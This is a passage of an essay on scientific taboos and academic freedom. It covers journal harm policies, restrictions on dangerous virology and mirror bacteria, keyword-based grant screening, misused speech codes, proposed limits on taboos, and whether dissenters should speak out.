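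Choosing a more promising question is an ordinary scientific judgement, and people can disagree with it without breaking a taboo. Petitioning for a paper's retraction goes beyond that judgement, even if Alfano and his co-authors sincerely thought the paper fell below academic standards. The journal's editors invited them to revise their reply to address the paper instead of the decision to publish it, but they declined. *Hereditarianism Without Races?* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2026) objects that their main argument fails because someone can explain a difference between two groups genetically without thinking that the groups are natural kinds. Pupils in one city could be taller than pupils in another for genetic reasons, although no biologist would treat either city's pupils as a natural kind. The objection leaves open whether any such explanation is true of racial groups.

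### Journals that weigh harm to groups

Journals can enforce something like Kitcher's duty by refusing to publish. A 2020 paper in *Nature Communications* reported that young scientists, especially women, had less successful careers if their senior co-authors were women. The researchers retracted it that year after an outcry. Critics objected to its message and to its method, since writing a paper with someone doesn't make that person a mentor. The journal said it would in future consider the potential harms of such studies as well as their benefits.

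In August 2022 *Nature Human Behaviour* published broader guidance in an editorial that began, "Although academic freedom is fundamental, it is not unbounded." Ethics rules already protected research participants, and the editors wanted to protect others whom publication might harm. They reserved the right to ask for changes to an article, and in severe cases to refuse or retract it, if it assumed that one human group was inherently superior to another. The same applied to content that undermined, or "could reasonably be perceived" to undermine, a group's rights and dignity. The editors promised to use the guidance cautiously and to consult ethics experts and advocacy groups where necessary.

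Pinker announced that he would no longer review for the journal, publish in it or cite it, and called it "an enforcer of a political creed". He asked how readers could know whether the editors had checked its articles for truth or for political correctness. Much of the guidance is unobjectionable, since few journals would want to print slurs, and asking authors to explain what their results don't imply may prevent misunderstandings. But the wording about perception makes publication depend partly on how readers might react, and authors can't check before submitting a paper whether an advocacy group will find it demeaning.

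A public policy like this is also the kind of official step Kitcher expected to backfire. If the journal publishes a sound study that finds no difference between two groups, a reader who knows the policy may wonder whether the editors would have printed the opposite result, just as people discount what experts tell them when they know about a taboo.

Richard Haier, who edited the journal *Intelligence*, took a different view when critics accused it of publishing racist work. Haier (2020) accepted that editors have to balance legitimate sensitivities against the free exchange of findings, and that racists misuse data about group averages. But he thought it wrong to infer bad motives from the publication of studies that reviewers had approved without knowing who wrote them. Anonymous review protects authors from personal prejudice, but it doesn't guard against a bias that the reviewers share,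 which is why Longino wanted a diverse community.

### Research that could kill people directly

Kitcher argues that even the firmest defenders of free inquiry should make some exceptions. He imagines research showing that a certain mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish would explode with far more force than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Since anyone could buy the ingredients, he thinks scientists ought not to do the research.

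Virologists have faced this problem in practice. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone repeat the work, and flu researchers paused such experiments for about a year. The board later changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make flu and some other viruses more dangerous.

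The philosopher Janet Kourany argued in 2016 that if governments may restrict research on deadly viruses, they may also restrict research on differences in intelligence. She thought such research might harm as many people, by lowering their confidence and changing how others treat them. Cofnas replied that the evidence for the first effect is weak. In a 2018 study of more than 2,000 Dutch pupils, for example, reminding girls of the stereotype about women and mathematics didn't lower their scores. That result doesn't rule out harm from being treated differently by others. He also pointed out that authorities who hold back a recipe for a virus openly say why, whereas people who discourage research on group differences often claim that science has already settled the matter.

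Kitcher's reasoning about bans suggests that a ban on studying a group can strengthen the belief that harms it, whereas any resentment or suspicion caused by a ban on making a virus more contagious doesn't make the virus spread. The danger from a virus also doesn't depend on how most people interpret a finding, since one careless technician or one terrorist may be enough to cause an outbreak. H1N1 flu, which had disappeared in the 1950s, returned in 1977, probably because of a laboratory or vaccine-trial accident.

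The size of the risk is still uncertain. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths, because a pandemic, even if unlikely, could kill so many people. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, calculated that with his own laboratory's safety measures, an escape that spread between people would be expected less than once in 33 billion years. Both sides could at least argue about accident rates and infections, and change their estimates as new figures came in.

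In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed versions of those in ordinary life, unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognise such bacteria and that few natural predators could eat them, and they published a 299-page technical report on the dangers. Nobody had come close to making one, so the warning disrupted very little existing research. One of the scientists, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

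## How taboos are abused, and what limits would prevent it

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria named one kind of organism and published their reasons. People who enforce taboos are rarely so careful. Some extend a taboo to subjects it was never meant to cover, and others take it over and use it against the people it was meant to protect.

### Rules that spread to nearby questions

In 2021 Texas legislators passed a law that journalists called a ban on critical race theory, which explains racial inequality mainly by laws and institutions instead of personal prejudice. The law barred schools from teaching that one race is inherently superior to another or that anyone should feel guilty because of their race, but it didn't mention the theory. It also told teachers who discussed controversial current issues to explore contending perspectives. That October an administrator in Southlake,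 apparently trying to keep teachers out of trouble, advised those who kept a book about the Holocaust in the classroom to offer one with an opposing view too. The legislators hadn't wanted this, and the superintendent apologised.

In late 2025 the regents of the Texas A&M University System adopted a rule against advocating "race or gender ideology" in courses. The Texas Tribune reports that they acted after a student's secret recording of a professor discussing gender identity went viral. In January 2026, days before term began, administrators told the philosopher Martin Peterson to remove the units on race and gender and some Plato readings from his introductory course, or teach a different course. Peterson wrote for PEN America that the problem was a passage of the *Symposium* about same-sex love and a possible third gender. The university replied that it hadn't banned Plato, since other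 sections of the course still assigned him. Those sections, however, had no units on race and gender. The dean told colleagues that the rule might affect about 200 courses in the college.

Administrators with progressive aims have made similar mistakes. In 2022 Erika López Prater, who taught art history at Hamline University in Minnesota, showed her class a fourteenth-century painting of the Prophet Muhammad, after warning students and letting them look away. A Muslim student complained, an administrator called the class Islamophobic, and the university dropped its plan to have her teach the next term. A Muslim patron had commissioned the painting, so enforcing a norm against demeaning Muslims was keeping students from Muslim art.

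Officials who have to check thousands of documents may search for words instead of reading. In 2025 the National Science Foundation screened grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion. According to the University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding*, the agency's search terms included "ally", "institutional" and "traumatic", which would also appear in a study of traumatic brain injury.

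The National Institutes of Health (NIH) did much the same, according to researchers who sued it in September 2026. The *Complaint* (2026) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents them, alleges that the agency cancelled more than 4,000 projects and now screens grants for 235 terms. One plaintiff, the surgeon Arghavan Salles, says she had to apply for money without using the words "gender", "equity" or "sexual", although she has studied sexual harassment for 15 years. Another, quoted in the ACLU's *Researchers Challenge NIH Screening of Grants for Disfavored Viewpoints* (2026), lost funding for a study of Alzheimer's disease in communities at high risk of it.

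The court hasn't yet tested these claims, but independent evidence shows that researchers changed their wording. The BMJ Group describes a study of 17,701 new NIH grants in which words related to diversity became 25 per cent rarer between January 2024 and June 2025. Much of the drop came in November 2024, before the new government took office, so its policies can't explain all of it. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison of the same 1,967 grants in both years, which found that diversity words disappeared from their summaries at ten times the rate of ordinary words.

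### Rules that change hands

The National Science Foundation took its search terms from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz, who accused the Biden administration of politicising science. A complaint about political interference was thus used to interfere in the other direction. In *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More*, Quinn (2026) describes how the Trump administration has since steered research towards its own priorities, for example by funding studies of an alleged link between gender dysphoria and violence. The Texas A&M regents likewise put their rule into the university system's civil rights policy.

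Elected governments are entitled to decide what research to fund. The researchers suing the NIH accept this, but they object that officials are using the money to suppress opinions. Courts have partly agreed. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal over cancelled grants at the University of California. According to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026), this leaves in place a ruling that the cancellations probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

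People can also use a rule against the minority it was meant to protect. In 1988 the University of Michigan forbade speech that stigmatised people for their race, sex and other characteristics. A federal judge struck the code down the following year. By then, according to the civil liberties lawyer Nadine Strossen, white students had accused Black students of racist speech in more than 20 cases. She found only two cases in which the university had punished speech as racist, and both involved speech by Black students or on their behalf.

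### Moral objections presented as scientific ones

In 2018 the philosophers Robert Simpson and Amia Srinivasan defended barring some speakers from universities. They argued that a history department needn't invite a Holocaust denier, because he lacks competence in history. They added that if every qualified expert in the relevant fields came to reject a controversial view, such as Germaine Greer's view that trans women are not women, universities might be justified in excluding its supporters.

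In *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to "Disciplinary Competence"* (*Journal of Controversial Ideas*), Sokal (2026) objects that defenders of no-platforming who appeal to disciplinary competence have moved from judging how people reason to judging what they conclude. Biology departments today don't invite creationists, and Soviet biology departments around 1950 didn't invite geneticists. The accepted experts agreed with one another in both cases, so we can't distinguish the cases by counting experts. But modern biologists reached their agreement through two centuries of open debate, whereas Soviet biologists could be fired, imprisoned or shot for dissenting.

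Sokal's main example is a panel on why biological sex remains a necessary category in anthropology, which the American Anthropological Association and its Canadian counterpart cancelled in 2023 after accepting it. They said publicly that the panel relied on assumptions contrary to the "settled science in our discipline". But they told the panellists that the ideas would "cause harm" to transgender and gay members, and they headed their public statement "No Place For Transphobia in Anthropology". Sokal concludes that the appeal to science was a smokescreen, and he answers it with the standard biological definition of sex, which is based on the size of reproductive cells.

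The organisers may sincerely have had both objections, and they also accused the panel of assuming what it set out to prove, which its main organiser denied. But conferences accept plenty of papers that turn out to be wrong, so the alleged harm is a much likelier reason for cancelling this panel after accepting it. Members could have debated that reason openly if the associations had relied on it alone.

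The government has used the same kind of excuse. In 2025 the NIH told researchers whose grants it was cancelling that their work rested on "artificial and non-scientific categories", although outside scientists had approved it in two rounds of review. According to a summary by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, the plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit argued that the agency had never defined the forbidden categories and that its reasoning was circular. The trial judge called the agency's conduct "breathtakingly arbitrary and capricious". *Fact Check, Part 3*, a newsletter by 27unihted that is critical of the NIH, quotes a defence, apparently from the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, that the aim is to exclude politicised research with no chance of improving health. That is a reasonable standard, but a word search can't show whether a study meets it.

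### Rules that hide their own costs

In 2014 an inquiry led by Alexis Jay estimated that men had sexually exploited about 1,400 children in the English town of Rotherham over 16 years. Victims described most of the men as Asian. Several council staff told the inquiry that they had been nervous about identifying the men's ethnic origins for fear of seeming racist, and others remembered managers telling them not to do so. This silence was only part of the failure, since Jay also found that police had treated many of the girls with contempt.

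In 2025 Louise Casey's national audit for the government found that the authorities had not recorded ethnicity for two-thirds of the perpetrators of such group abuse. People who thought the silence was a mistake therefore had no national figures to prove it, and innocent men of Pakistani heritage had none to answer with when people accused their whole community.

American conservatives did something similar with research on guns. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from spending injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control", and cut its budget by the amount it had been spending on gun research. The agency stopped funding nearly all gun research, which left little evidence for anyone who wanted to show that the restriction was causing deaths. Jay Dickey, the congressman who had sponsored the restriction, later regretted it and in 2012 publicly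 called for more research. Congress did not set aside money for gun research again until the end of 2019.

### Six limits and how they fare

One proposal is to forbid an act, or advocacy of it, but leave people free to study it. The ban on torture works this way, since lawyers could argue publicly about torture warrants while torture remained a crime. Rules against advocacy have done worse, because advocacy is much harder to separate from inquiry than an act is. Texas A&M's rule is that no course will "advocate race or gender ideology, or topics related to sexual orientation", although nobody can advocate a topic. FIRE (2026) objected in a letter to the dean that Peterson's readings had only discussed these subjects. A finding that some gun law saves lives also sounds like an argument for the law, so officials who feared Congress avoided the research altogether.

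Another proposal is to say openly that the taboo exists and why. The scientists who opposed mirror bacteria did this, so others could check their reasoning. The NIH did the opposite. NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include 'Health Equity,' 'Structural Racism'* reports that Bhattacharya had indicated there would be no "banned words". But according to Government Executive (2026), staff had to certify whether a text-analysis tool had flagged a grant without being given the list of words it looked for, and they pieced together a list from grants that had caused problems. An undisclosed rule like this would fail Bok's test of public defence.

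A taboo adopted openly can still be a bad one, but it is easier to attack. Because the House of Representatives had openly adopted its rule against slavery petitions, John Quincy Adams, a former president then serving in Congress, could attack it by name, and Northerners who cared little about slavery resented losing their right to petition. The House eventually repealed the rule. Announcing a taboo may sometimes strengthen the belief it targets, as Kitcher feared a ban on studying racial differences would. In those cases it is better to have no taboo than a secret one.

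Narrow rules do less damage. Since 1990 British law has forbidden anyone to grow a human embryo in a lab for more than 14 days. Researchers know exactly what the rule forbids, and in 2016 a team in Cambridge worked up to day 13. But a taboo that protects a falsehood is hard to keep narrow. Soviet officials wanted to hide how many people had died in the famine of 1932–33, so when the 1937 census counted millions fewer people than the government expected, Stalin suppressed the results, and the police arrested the statisticians in charge.

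A review date helps only if someone can bring evidence to the review. During its pause on funding risky flu experiments, the American government commissioned studies of their risks and benefits, and ended the pause with new rules for approving them. Congress attached its restriction on gun research to an annual spending bill and kept renewing it each year, with little new research to show what harm it was doing. For a review to be useful, whoever sets it up would therefore need to pay people to look for the harm the rule does, and promise not to punish them for what they find.

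People can also protect a place for dissent. The *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, which Peter Singer founded with two other philosophers, reviews papers like other journals but lets authors use pseudonyms. This shields them from angry colleagues, but they can't easily list the paper in a job application or defend it at a conference. When publication could be dangerous, the discussion has to be private. The advisory board that considered the bird flu experiments read the full papers, so members who thought the danger was exaggerated could argue from the details.

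Such a place can also preserve a subject while a bad taboo is in force. From 1958 the physicists Igor Kurchatov and Igor Tamm helped Soviet geneticists find work inside the country's atomic energy institute, where Lysenko had little influence. When the authorities dropped his theories, there were still people who could teach genetics.

Accepting only rules that you would still accept if your opponents enforced them would prevent most abuse. The 14-day rule passes this test because a conservative and a progressive would count the days the same way, but the Michigan speech code fails because its effect depended on who decided what was stigmatising. Sokal applies the same test to departments. If gender studies scholars could stop biologists from inviting a speaker, biologists could stop gender studies from inviting theirs, and neither could host anyone on a disputed question.

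Neutral rules have protected both sides, so restraint can be worthwhile even for people who believe their opponents will censor them anyway. In its letter defending Peterson's right to teach about race and gender, FIRE relies partly on a 1992 ruling in favour of Michael Levin, a professor whom City College in New York had investigated for his writings on race and intelligence. Many people who would defend one of these professors would have wanted the other silenced.

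### When someone doubts a protected belief

These limits are advice for people who make rules, but someone who already lives under a bad taboo has to decide whether to speak. In his 2017 blog post *The Kolmogorov option*, Scott Aaronson recommends the example of Andrei Kolmogorov, the mathematician who defended Mendel's ratios in 1940. Kolmogorov said nothing in public against Stalin's terror, but he did great mathematics, founded schools for gifted children, and quietly protected Jewish researchers from official antisemitism.

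Aaronson, a computer scientist, argues that a lone dissenter usually achieves nothing. The authorities may already suspect that he is right, and a better argument only makes him look more dangerous. So Aaronson thinks the dissenter should build "fortresses of truth" in subjects the authorities don't care about, such as pure mathematics, and wait until the ideology is weak enough for several people to bring it down together.

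Kolmogorov usually kept quiet, but he still did wrong. In 1936 he joined other mathematicians in testifying against his former teacher, Nikolai Luzin, by many accounts because the police had threatened to expose his relationship with another man. Nor did he always keep quiet. In his paper on Mendel, he chose a dispute that he could settle with a calculation in his own field.

Aaronson has a different rule for his own life as a tenured professor in a democracy. He tries to share what he thinks is true even when it is unpopular, but often stays silent if it might hurt people, such as by spreading a negative stereotype. He may speak anyway if he can't otherwise protect something he cares about, such as free inquiry. Sparing people's feelings is a good reason for tact, but the rule is weak when he isn't sure what is hurtful, because he then defers to his culture's leading intellectuals, who may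 be the people enforcing the taboo.

Scott Alexander replied two months later in *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He imagines every government declaring that thunder comes before lightning. Nothing practical depends on this, but officials can't admit that they are pretending. They have to say that they love the truth and have discovered that the old view was wrong, so honest people will believe them and write in with corrections. The mathematician Leonid Kantorovich did something like this when he wrote to Stalin's government to explain how it could run the economy better, and Alexander says historians are still puzzled that he survived.

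In the parable, the most curious students are the most likely to notice the mistake, so the government punishes them and dismisses the teachers who trained them. Keeping quiet has no downside only for people who know that everyone else is pretending too. Alexander therefore thinks that those who understand the situation must run a whisper network to warn newcomers what not to say and reassure them that their doubts are sensible. This is risky, because a newcomer may report them, and the police won't care that the network keeps good scientists out of trouble.

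One reader objected that nobody would enforce a falsehood so useless and so easy to check. Real orthodoxies are harder to test, and somebody benefits from them. The damage also need not reach every subject, since Soviet mathematicians remained among the best in the world for decades while their government lied about economics and history. Soviet biology fits the parable much better. In 1940 the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, and he died in prison in 1943.

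The forum post *Taboo Truth* advises people to go along with a noble lie when speaking out would harm them too much. It suggests that before speaking out, they ask why this truth attracts them, and whether it is only because it contradicts the first big lie they noticed. They should also ask whether they have enough standing to survive, whether someone better placed could make the case, and whether opinion is changing anyway. When a reader suggested getting an unsuspecting person to raise the subject, others pointed out that this person would suffer for it and probably argue badly.

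These are sensible questions, but people can always find a reason to wait. Those who wait until they have more standing also have more to lose by speaking. In the survey by Clark and colleagues, tenured psychologists censored themselves as much as junior ones did.

The case for speaking is strongest when other people are relying on the false belief. Joshi warns that if everyone keeps quiet, nobody can put the evidence together. One reader told Aaronson that Galileo could justifiably recant because nobody would die from believing that the Sun goes round the Earth, whereas Lysenko's theories led to many deaths. Even a small chance of preventing those deaths might justify the risk of speaking out. If one protest in a thousand would end a policy that kills 100,000 people, each protest saves 100 lives on average. Aaronson could answer that in 1940 a protest had practically no chance of success,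 and that a protester might have endangered his students as well as himself.

Scientists' chance of opposing Lysenko depended on timing and on how many others joined them. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, about 300 Soviet scientists signed a letter against Lysenko. He lost the presidency of the agricultural academy the next year, though he later got it back. In 1964 the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke in the Academy of Sciences against electing one of Lysenko's allies, and the members rejected the candidate. Khrushchev, who had protected Lysenko, fell from power that October, and Lysenko lost his institute in 1965. The scientists had made their opposition known before Khrushchev's fall, though they didn't cause it.

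Dissenters in a democracy seldom face prison, so they have less excuse for waiting. They also have options between public defiance and silence. Jayne Senior, who ran a youth project in Rotherham, spent years reporting the abuse of girls to officials who did little about it. Eventually she passed documents to Andrew Norfolk, a reporter at *The Times*, so he did not have to rely on her word. His articles led the council to commission Jay's inquiry.
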